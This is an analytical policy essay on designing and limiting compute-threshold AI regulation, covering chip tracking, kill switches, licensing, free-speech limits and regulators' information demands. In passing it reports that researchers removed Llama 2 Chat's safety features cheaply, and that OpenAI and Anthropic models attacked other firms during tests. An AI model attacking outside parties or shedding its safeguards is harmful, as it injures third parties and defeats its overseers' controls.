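A compute threshold assumes that training compute indicates something worth regulating. Gupta and Reddie (2026), writing about weapons in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that it mostly does not. Ukraine's military, for example, uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. A data set of Chinese origin exists for training software to find radar and missile components on American and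 allied destroyers. A threshold would miss small systems like these while covering large models that nobody is turning into weapons. Among the firms it covers, it would also burden small laboratories more than big companies, which can more easily absorb the cost of reports and evaluations.

They also raise a political objection, which matters more for safeguards. When a law doesn't define the harm it is meant to prevent, officials can move the threshold without meeting any standard of evidence, and it becomes something to bargain over. Their example is the January 2025 US framework for controlling the spread of AI chips and models. Within four months, the next administration announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy rather than any finding about misuse.

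Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, would look instead at a system's purpose and training data. They say a heavy pickup truck driven slowly by a careful driver is less dangerous than a small car driven by a teenager at 90 miles an hour. They are probably right about bias, unreliable answers and disinformation, which occur in models of every size. But their approach has a serious drawback as a way of limiting a regulator, because rules about use apply to anyone who deploys AI in a sensitive setting, including small firms and clinics, and judging training data means asking developers to disclose much more about it. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that gathering such information in one place raises the risk of misuse and competitive harm. They would also keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny, which is close to what defenders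 of thresholds recommend.

Better algorithms are a harder problem for those defenders. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that improved algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that continued for three years, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Changing a model after training takes even less compute. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. Developers can also now improve a model's results by having it compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training FLOP does not include that compute.

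Cheaper chips and larger budgets are reasons to raise the threshold, so that ordinary firms stay outside it, while more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that dangerous capabilities stay covered. A legislature has to decide what the threshold is for before it can choose between these. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the compute needed for a given level of capability, which falls over time, from the compute needed to be at the frontier, which rises. A law meant to cover the frontier should therefore raise its threshold. California's review clause fits this purpose because it calls for officials to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

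A law meant to prevent a particular capability from spreading would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and it would soon cover people whom a compute regulator should leave alone. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models might be used to design weapons. At the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $234,000, which a university laboratory could afford. There may be good reasons to regulate that laboratory's work, but a rule on handling dangerous biological data or materials would intrude less on everyone else who rents chips.

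### Regulating the company instead

A rival proposal would place duties on companies instead of models. The law would cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeded a set amount, and would apply to how that developer manages risk across everything it builds.

Under this approach, a large developer could not escape the law by training a more efficient model or by shifting computation from training to run time. It would know from its budget whether the law applied, months before training a model. The law would also cover the risks of models that a company uses internally and never sells.

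Covering only large companies would do less about a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature said in its findings that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that additional legislation might then be needed. A company-wide duty also gives the regulator a reason to look at a firm's harmless products, so the duty needs tighter limits on what officials may ask. It is also easier to single out one company when the law covers only a few.

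SB 53 uses both a model test and a company test. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the heavier duties depend on the revenue of the whole group and concern how the company manages risk. This combination looks better than either test alone for keeping small firms out. Its weak point is the use of revenue, because a laboratory that spends $400 million of investors' money on a training run and has no sales escapes the heavier duties, while one with the same model and a high-revenue parent does not. Spending on AI development would be a more direct measure, although companies have more freedom in how they classify research costs than in how they report sales.

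### Moving the line

Yearly review is the mildest method. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. New York's new office must include any recommended updates in a yearly report from 2028. In both states, elected lawmakers still decide who comes under the law, and the public can see what the experts advised. But lawmakers can ignore the advice, and each year that they do, more firms come under the law. Sastry and colleagues mention the American programme for controlling dangerous germs and toxins as a possible model. Its statute requires a review of the programme's list at least every two years.

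A delegated act lets an executive body amend a law within limits set by the legislature. The EU AI Act says the Commission "shall" change the compute threshold this way, but only "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, so in practice the Commission decides when it must act. Changing the threshold by delegated act should be quick, but so far it has not been. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and at the end of July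 the threshold was the same.

The French and German position also shows why the power to change a threshold quickly has risks as well as benefits. A government may want a threshold moved because it is out of date, because its own companies are just above it, or both. The law could reduce this risk by letting the regulator raise the threshold by itself but requiring a new statute to lower it. The regulator could then release firms from the law quickly but could not extend its own reach. However, if a dangerous capability appeared below the threshold, the regulator could not cover it until the new statute passed.

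Indexing adjusts a threshold without a new decision each time. The $500 million revenue test could simply follow inflation, as the $10,000 cash threshold should have. With 3% inflation and no adjustment, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. For a compute threshold, someone has to choose the index. Tying it to the price of compute would hold the cost of reaching it constant. With chips at $2.50 an hour, the state threshold would have to rise to roughly 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP to keep that cost at about $520 million. Setting it at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run would keep the law aimed at the frontier however fast the frontier moved. But developers keep the size of their runs secret, so a smaller company could not work out the threshold. The regulator would need reliable information from the leading developers to calculate a fixed figure,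 and would need to publish it well before it took effect.

An expiry clause can apply to the threshold alone rather than the whole statute, so that the threshold lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces the decision that the Treasury avoided for fifty years. But a large developer can exploit the deadline, because the companies under the law gain if the legislature fails to agree. The drafter can reduce this risk by choosing what happens at the deadline. For example, a threshold of 10^26 could rise automatically to 3 × 10^26 after three years unless the legislature voted for another number. Inaction would then release the firms just above the old threshold and keep the largest developers covered.

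An automatic rise of this kind, with a yearly public review in between, seems the best protection for ordinary firms if the law is meant to monitor the frontier. The exact multiple matters less than who has to act. The legislature would have to vote to keep firms covered, whereas under the bank rule people stayed covered until an official chose to exempt them.

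## Limiting what a control can require

A company covered by the rules also needs to know what the regulator can require of it. An official can do more harm by misusing a remote off-switch, which can shut a company down within hours, than by misusing a reporting duty, which reveals the company's secrets to the official. A law can therefore make the regulator prove more before it imposes a harsher requirement.

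### From reporting to remote shutdown

The table ranks seven requirements roughly by how much control they take from a company. In an outside evaluation, someone independent of the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities. The findings in the last column are proposals, not existing law.

| Requirement | What an abuser could do with it | Finding to demand first |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of chips and training runs | Learn who is building what, and tip off a favoured rival | Systems of this size could cause a harm that the law names, and public sources do not reveal them |
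| Customer checks by suppliers | Identify a critic's backers, or frighten suppliers out of serving it | Banned or dangerous users get compute from suppliers of this kind |
| Outside evaluation | Choose a hostile evaluator, or keep asking for one more test | A named dangerous ability is plausible, and the developer's own tests cannot settle the question |
| Licence to train a model or buy chips | Delay without ever refusing, or trade approval for a favour | The harm would be too large to compensate afterwards |
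| Usage cap | Hold one company at its present size while its rivals grow | This customer's plans carry such a harm, and a milder condition would not prevent it |
| Location tracking in the chip | Map a company's sites, then extend the tracker to collect more | Smugglers are diverting chips of this type, and inspections miss them |
| Remote shutdown | Stop a company at once, with no cloud provider or court in the way | Grave harm is imminent, nobody closer to the chips can stop it, and independent testers have failed to hijack the switch |

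A legislature or agency can make some of these findings once, in public, about a whole class of systems or suppliers. Caps and shutdowns also need a finding about the particular company. Otherwise an official could use a general finding that large training runs are dangerous to act only against a developer that had criticised the president.

Location tracking ranks high here because a tracker built into hardware can outlast the law that required it. A reporting duty ends when the legislature repeals it, but trackers stay in every chip already sold, and a later government may find other uses for them. The ranking is debatable, since a chip's location is less sensitive than the results of a safety test, and a tracker alone doesn't stop anyone from working.

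Officials can use a licensing power to get around these limits, because an official who may refuse a licence may also grant it on conditions, and those conditions can include any other requirement in the table. The laboratory tests that BIS requires for exports of chips like the H200 to China at least relate to the risk, whereas a demand for a stake in the company would not. A statute should therefore require the same findings for a licence condition as for a separate order imposing the same requirement. US law already prohibits one kind of condition, a charge for an export licence.

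### When control in advance is justified

Policymakers often prefer to penalize harm after it occurs, through a fine, a tax or other means. Sastry and colleagues describe compute controls as blunt by comparison, because they apply before anyone knows whether a project will be harmful or useful. They would reserve these controls for harms too large for any company to pay for afterwards, and they say that catastrophic and national security risks are often of this kind.

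Liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent damage greater than it can pay for. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the developer's assets are worth $2 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer can pay at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would cost far less than the expected damage, yet a developer that considered only its liability would not take it. If the possible damage were $1 billion, the developer could pay in full, and the prospect of a lawsuit would give it roughly the right incentive.

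Suppose a developer wants to train a successor to a model that, in independent tests, gave untrained people usable instructions for making a virus more contagious. The developer plans to publish the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy weights once they are public, no court could recall them, and nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The regulator would be justified in withholding compute until the developer agreed to an outside evaluation before release, but that would not automatically justify restricting everything else the developer does.

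A model that screens job applicants and wrongly rejects older ones fails the test. The victims are identifiable, a court can award them lost wages, and an employer can stop using the model. A limit on the developer's compute would also delay its unrelated products, and it might not prevent the discrimination, since a small model can be just as biased.

The size of the harm is a weak limit by itself, because an official can describe almost anything as a possible catastrophe. National security is especially easy to invoke. In 2026 the US government cited it for penalties against Anthropic that one federal judge found to be retaliation. A statute can make the test harder to abuse by requiring the regulator to write down how the harm would happen and what evidence suggests it will. The regulator should also have to explain why a penalty after the event would not be enough.

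### Lists, bans and general tests

The simplest limit is a closed list of the measures a regulator may impose. A company can read the list and know the most that can be required of it, and a judge can enforce it without expertise in AI. But a new danger may need a measure nobody thought to list, and the regulator must then wait for the legislature to add it. Ending the list with "and other appropriate measures" would avoid the delay, and drafters are tempted to do this, but the listed measures would then be only examples of what the regulator can require.

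A list of forbidden measures leaves the regulator more discretion. It suits powers so easily abused that no emergency is likely to justify them, such as the power to order someone to stop publishing research. But it does not protect against harmful measures that the drafters did not foresee, and officials may be able to achieve most of a forbidden measure's effect by other means. For example, a regulator forbidden to switch off chips might require software updates that only it can approve.

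A general test can cover measures that the drafters of a list did not foresee. It allows the regulator to do what is necessary for an important purpose, provided it restricts people no more than the purpose requires. The test can be the strongest of these limits if the court applying it is sceptical, but it is almost worthless if the court accepts the regulator's word about necessity. It also gives companies less certainty than a list would, because they may learn whether a measure was lawful only after years of litigation.

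### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has written a general test of this kind into law. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use similar words for the strictest test in constitutional law, which governments usually fail.

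The Act's definitions are broad. "Computational resources" include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and services, so the right covers a rented cluster as well as a laptop. A government action can be a law, a permit, a test or an administrative practice. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The Act gives four examples: managing risk in critical infrastructure that AI controls, acting against fraud, protecting the public from people who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres.

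An earlier draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required restrictions to serve an interest in public health or safety. The enacted version dropped those words, so the government can rely on more purposes. The bill's title also once called for shutdown capabilities in critical infrastructure run by AI, but the law requires operators only to have a reasonable risk management policy. A plan they have prepared under federal rules meets that requirement.

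The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute and says the Act filled a glaring gap. However, the Act places only a narrow limit on compute regulators. It binds only state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law, so BIS can restrict chips as before. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) appears in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could amend it.

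In Montana, the Act could block many controls. A county that limited a data centre's noise could rely on the nuisance example, but one that banned new data centres to hold down electricity prices would have to show that no milder measure would work. A state licence for training runs would be the hardest to defend, because the state would have to show that it was "demonstrably" necessary. Before the first catastrophe, a regulator has only forecasts and test results as evidence, and a court might not accept them. The Act could therefore stop the controls that Sastry and colleagues see as the purpose of acting in advance. A duty to report training runs is more likely to survive, since a company that files a report can still use its computers as it likes.

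The Act protects use for "lawful purposes", so the state could argue that the right no longer applies once it has made a use unlawful. If courts accepted that argument, the test would restrain officials who administer rules but not the legislature that writes them.

The best design for a compute regime probably combines all three methods: a closed list of the kinds of measures the regulator can use, a short list of measures it can never use, and a test of necessity each time it uses a measure against someone. The necessity test should accept evidence from evaluations and near misses, so that the regulator doesn't have to wait for a disaster before it can act.

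### Tracking and shutdown in the chip

Controls inside the chip are the hardest to limit, because officials or manufacturers may be able to change what the controls do after the law has passed. The main American proposal for such controls is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from moving AI chips to China. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required every covered chip to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. A House committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

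Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, offered a looser text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to issue a final rule for exported data-centre chips. Each chip would need a "security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The text lists on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company that controls the chips, location checks by software, and "various other mechanisms" that the Secretary finds can show diversion. An exporter might therefore comply without a tracker in the chip, but the list is open-ended.

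By November the Senate's defence bill also contained the Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

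Nvidia has objected to shutdown on security grounds and to tracking on practical ones. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a kill switch a single point of failure, because anyone who gains control of it can use it against every chip that has one. Supporters point out that phone owners can already wipe a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replies that the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature, whereas a switch wired into a chip is permanent. The argument is strong, and it holds even if officials are honest. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

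Nvidia's conduct has since weakened the objection to tracking. Its monitoring software, which was optional at first, shows where each chip is but cannot disable it, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and will let Nvidia confirm their identity and location during BIS inspections. This wide use suggests that tracking cooperative customers is feasible, but tracking may not stop a determined smuggler. Nvidia also signalled that it was open to government limits on chip exports to US adversaries, which The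 Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift.

Supporters of the Act reply that a location check can be narrow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, points to checks based on "pings". A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away:

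maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing the key. The regulator needs to know only whether the chip is within range of its approved site, not its street address or anything about the work done on it.

This answers much of the privacy objection, as long as the law limits the check to that question. Nvidia's software collects far more, including power use, chip utilisation and traffic between machines, which can reveal what a customer is doing. The June text would also let the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. A ping cannot detect when a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and this gap will tempt officials to ask for more than location.

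The June text does not oblige the Secretary to require kill switches, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them either, although the campaign group says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The text provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. The same list of provisos preserves all the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law, which might include the power to attach conditions to a licence.

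A bare kill switch would not fit the text's definition of a security mechanism very well, because it does not show where a chip is. A chip that shuts down unless it can prove its location might fit. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could then require "enhanced" mechanisms. One sentence could ban such controls outright: "The Secretary may not require, under this or any other law, a mechanism that can disable a chip or reduce its performance." The drafters should also reconsider the clause that lets the Secretary vary the mechanism "by party", because it would let the Secretary apply lighter rules to a favoured company based on little more than the Secretary's view of foreign policy.

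The urgency of such a ban depends partly on what engineers can build. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud billing records and rough monitoring of power use are deployable now. Customer checks are rated only near-term, mainly because a customer can split its work among providers that don't share information. The least mature mechanisms include hardware-based enforcement and chips that count their own operations.

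A chip has enough room for security hardware. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But earlier researchers whom Ansari cites found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. One alternative, a single guard processor in a sealed case, would be easier to protect, but it creates the single point of failure that Nvidia warns about. Another, the performance counters already in the H100, would be cheap to adapt, but they are accessible through the chip's firmware and were not designed to resist tampering.

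Each of the scattered blocks would hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation, and the chip would need a new licence to continue. A regulator could then shut down a company by not issuing one, and there would be no order to publish and perhaps no decision to appeal. Any statute that allowed such chips should make renewal automatic unless the regulator refuses it and gives reasons.

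Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, not impossible, as the seals used by international nuclear inspectors do. That standard favours detection over automatic shutdown. A broken seal or failed location check gives an inspector a reason to visit, and the owner can explain a fault, such as a bad cable, before anyone cuts off the power. Cloud providers can already disconnect dangerous users from chips in ordinary data centres, so a remote switch would add the most against smuggled chips. However, the holders of those chips also have the strongest reasons to disable it.

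### Free speech and the Bernstein case

The US Constitution limits compute controls regardless of what a statute permits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that an agency would need new legislation from Congress before it could license AI models, because courts are reluctant to find such important powers in old statutes. A licensing scheme may also raise due process questions. The First Amendment's protection of speech is the hardest limit to predict.

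The leading case is about encryption. In the 1990s federal rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, sued the State Department, arguing that the rules prevented him from teaching it, presenting it at conferences or publishing it online. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. It also ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that lets officials stop speech before it happens. Officials had no deadline for a decision and no duty to defend a refusal before a judge.

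A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states sided with Bernstein in 1999. The ruling covered source code but not object code, the version that only instructs a machine. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Mark and Scher stress that the case is therefore not binding precedent and that the Supreme Court never decided the question.

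Bernstein gives little basis for challenging a limit on training runs, because the encryption rules in that case applied to the act of publishing. A cap on compute restricts only how much calculation a developer may do, and leaves it free to publish its code and describe its methods. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment altogether, and expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. These are predictions by people who support government approval of advanced models and want such regulation to survive.

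A developer could still argue that a cap restricts the means of producing speech, since people use language models to write. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because an exemption left only a few large papers paying it. Compute rules also single out a few large users of one input. The comparison is imperfect, because AI developers use compute for many things other than expression and a safety rule has a purpose unrelated to what anyone says. But the case is still a good reason to define a cap by the amount of compute or by a dangerous capability, and never by a model's opinions.

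Rules about research would be much harder to defend. If the government classified AI research and forbade its publication, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint, which would require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A compute regulator doesn't need the power to classify research and forbid its publication. A statute should explicitly deny it that power, along with any power to make silence a condition of a licence.

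Mark and Scher think courts would apply a more lenient standard to a licence requirement for training or releasing a model, even if they decided that speech was involved. Courts can accept a licensing scheme that affects speech if it has adequate procedural protections, which the encryption rules lacked. A compute statute should therefore set a deadline for each licensing decision and provide prompt access to a judge.

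## Limiting the information a regulator may demand and keep

A regulator needs facts about an applicant to decide on a licence by a deadline, but any fact it collects can later leak or be used for another purpose. An official demands the information, the company sends it, the regulator stores it, other agencies ask to see it, and it should eventually be deleted. A law that limits only the demand would still let officials share the information for decades.

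### A request about one large customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how the US government could require cloud firms to check their customers, which Microsoft had already called for. The scheme borrows from banking, and the same idea underlies the diligence duties in BIS's November 2026 rule. The provider would record the customer's legal identity, its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries, ask for a broad statement of purpose and then monitor how much compute the customer used. It would report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and the other records would stay with the provider.

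Leaving the records with the provider protects privacy well only if the profile is narrow. The warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest include a place on a sanctions list, but also a director's affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern" and a request for much more compute than leading models normally need. An official could combine enough of these signs to match almost any ambitious laboratory with foreign staff. The profile should therefore be set out in a published rule rather than a private letter to the provider, even though publication helps some evaders.

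Suppose a law imposes duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. An official wants to know whether it covers a customer that has rented 8,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 8,000 × 24 × 60, or 11.52 million chip-hours. An H100's rated speed is highest on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,980 trillion operations a second. Even if every chip ran at that speed without a pause, the total would be

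11.52 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The customer cannot have exceeded the compute threshold with these chips, so the official can close the inquiry knowing only the type of chip and the hours of use.

If the customer had rented 30,000 H100s for 90 days, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 6.9 × 10^25 at the more realistic 30% of 16-bit speed. Chip-hours alone can't settle this case, so the official has a reason to ask how the chips are networked. Thirty separate groups of 1,000 chips with slow links between them would be poorly suited to one large training run. They wouldn't rule one out, because Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The official would then ask the developer for its own count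 before asking the provider for anything more.

The table sorts the fields an official might want. The first seven rows include everything a rule about the amount of compute normally needs.

| Field | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company name and registration number | Regulator | Shows who owes the duty, and is usually public already |
| Names and nationalities of owners | Regulator, if the rule bars certain owners | Lets officials check a list of banned parties |
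| Owners' home addresses and birth dates | Provider keeps them until a name matches a list | Needed only to tell two people with the same name apart |
| Chip type and number | Regulator | Sets the greatest possible speed |
| Chip-hours, as a monthly total | Regulator | Sets the greatest possible size of a training run |
| How the chips are networked | Regulator, in a few broad classes | Helps to distinguish one large run from many small jobs |
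| Stated purpose | Regulator, as "training", "serving users" or "other" | A fuller answer reveals business plans, and the provider can rarely verify it |
| Origin of internet traffic | Provider, unless evidence points to a banned user | Reveals where staff and users are |
| Minute-by-minute power and chip use | Nobody, by default | Can reveal what kind of work the customer does and when |
| Code, training data and model weights | Nobody, under a compute rule | Not needed to count operations, and worth stealing |
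| Prompts and answers | Nobody, under a compute rule | They belong partly to users who have never dealt with the provider |

Egan and Heim also leave content out of their proposal. They observe that a provider can run the checks from its billing and order records, without seeing customers' code or data. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see either. A duty to report content would force these providers to withdraw that protection from every customer to inspect a few.

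Because these fields leave out content, the regulator cannot use them to tell whether a model is dangerous. If a law requires tests for dangerous abilities, the tester needs access to the model. The power to demand that access should be separate, and it should be used against the developer after the findings required for an outside evaluation have been made. Otherwise an official could obtain a model by calling the request a customer check.

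Providers may also send more than the regulator asks for. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their duty to report cash transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A cloud provider that can be fined only for reporting too little will likewise report anything doubtful. The statute can correct this by listing the permitted fields and requiring the regulator to return anything else unread. A question that asks for "any other relevant information" is a sign that the limit on demands is failing.

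### The EU's test of necessity

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model for the documents that the Act makes it keep, and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

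Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, is worded more strictly. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it "as soon as it is no longer needed" for its original purpose. The article names source code among the secrets they must protect. These limits are good as written, but the Commission first decides what is necessary, and a company that disagrees risks a fine while it contests the request.

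Article 91 would not support the request about the 30,000 chips because it applies to companies that provide models, not to firms that only rent out chips. The Commission would have to put its questions to the developer, who would then at least know about them.

The Commission gained the power to send such requests on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests. One concerned safety and security, including protection of models against theft and misuse, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other concerned compliance with copyright rules and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright set, whereas a Commission spokesman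 quoted by MLex, a regulatory news service, gave that number for requests about safety, security and training together. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. She spoke after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had attacked other firms during tests.

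The copyright requests look easy to justify, because the Act already obliges companies to publish a summary of their training data. The safety requests also have a clear purpose, but full answers would give one office in Brussels descriptions of how several leading developers guard their models. Public accounts give only the topics of the requests, so outsiders can't judge whether each question was necessary. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it has a strong reason to answer even excessive questions.

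If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. According to CMS, a law firm, the draft procedural rules for such evaluations would let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The draft also gave companies the right to be heard and to see the file before a fine. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the company comments on preliminary findings in writing, "succinctly" and within a period set by the Commission. These rights help a company contest a penalty, but they come too late to stop an official from reading information the company should never have had to send.

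### The American test of relevance

American courts require less of the agency. An agency can issue its own written demand for records, called an administrative subpoena, but must go to court to enforce it if a company refuses. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a demand is reasonable if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant". It added that an agency may investigate even out of "nothing more than official curiosity".

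Relevance is a much weaker limit than necessity. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments it learned from, so an official could argue that both numbers are relevant to whether a company passed 10^26 FLOP. They are also among the figures a rival would most like to have, and the official in the example above could answer the question without them. Legislators who want the stricter test have to write "necessary" into the statute and add that information is not necessary if the regulator could answer its question from a less revealing record.

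Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before complying. Review is required only when a hotelier objects, and the police can guard the register in the meantime to stop anyone from altering it.

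A cloud provider's customer file closely resembles a hotel register, so a compute regulator could follow the same sequence: order the provider to preserve the records, then let a judge decide whether the provider must hand them over. The government might argue that renting out AI chips is a "closely regulated" industry, where inspectors need less permission. But the Court in *Patel* listed only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. If a statute gave providers the right to a review before they had to comply, that argument would be irrelevant.

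*Patel* protected the hotel but not its guests. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account. A cloud customer is in a similar position, and its provider has little reason to contest a demand for the customer's records, especially if the two compete. Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally gives a customer notice of a federal demand for bank records and a short time to challenge it. That Act covers only individuals and small partnerships, but a compute statute could give every customer notice and ten days to object, unless a judge agreed that notice would lead the customer to destroy evidence.

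### Between the provider and the shredder

Sastry and colleagues recommend secure channels and limited access for sensitive information but leave out the details. The statute can require the provider to encrypt the records it sends so that only named officials can open them. It can also require the provider to report usage figures under a code number and keep the key that links the code to a company. The regulator would obtain the key only if the figures crossed the threshold. If each customer had the same code at every provider, the regulator could also add up a customer's use across all of them. Egan and Heim propose that providers share such information with each other to catch customers who split their work, but American antitrust law may restrict that, and providers would learn about their competitors' customers. If records arrive as email attachments or turn up on a contractor's laptop,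 the rule on transfers has failed.

Hackers can steal the records a regulator keeps, and its own staff can leak them. In 2023 hackers based in China broke into the email of the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. The best-known leak from the financial system that inspired customer checks came from an insider. An official at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau gave a journalist thousands of confidential reports that banks had filed about suspicious payments, and she went to prison for it in 2021. She regarded herself as a whistleblower, and the reports exposed real failures by banks, but they also contained the details of people who had not been charged with anything.

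A statute can let officials view only the records related to their open cases. It can also require the system to log every viewing and someone outside the regulator to read the log. Viewings by officials with no related case are the first sign of misuse. The regulator can also plant a few invented customers among the real ones in its file. If an invented company's figures appear in a rival's sales pitch or on a criminal market, they must have come from the file. This helps reveal copying, which is hard to notice because the original records stay in place, but it can't catch a thief who copies only one genuine record.

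In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets learned at work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Another statute, or a valid regulation made under one, can authorize the disclosure. The penalty for violating the Act is up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act itself, but they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their documents.

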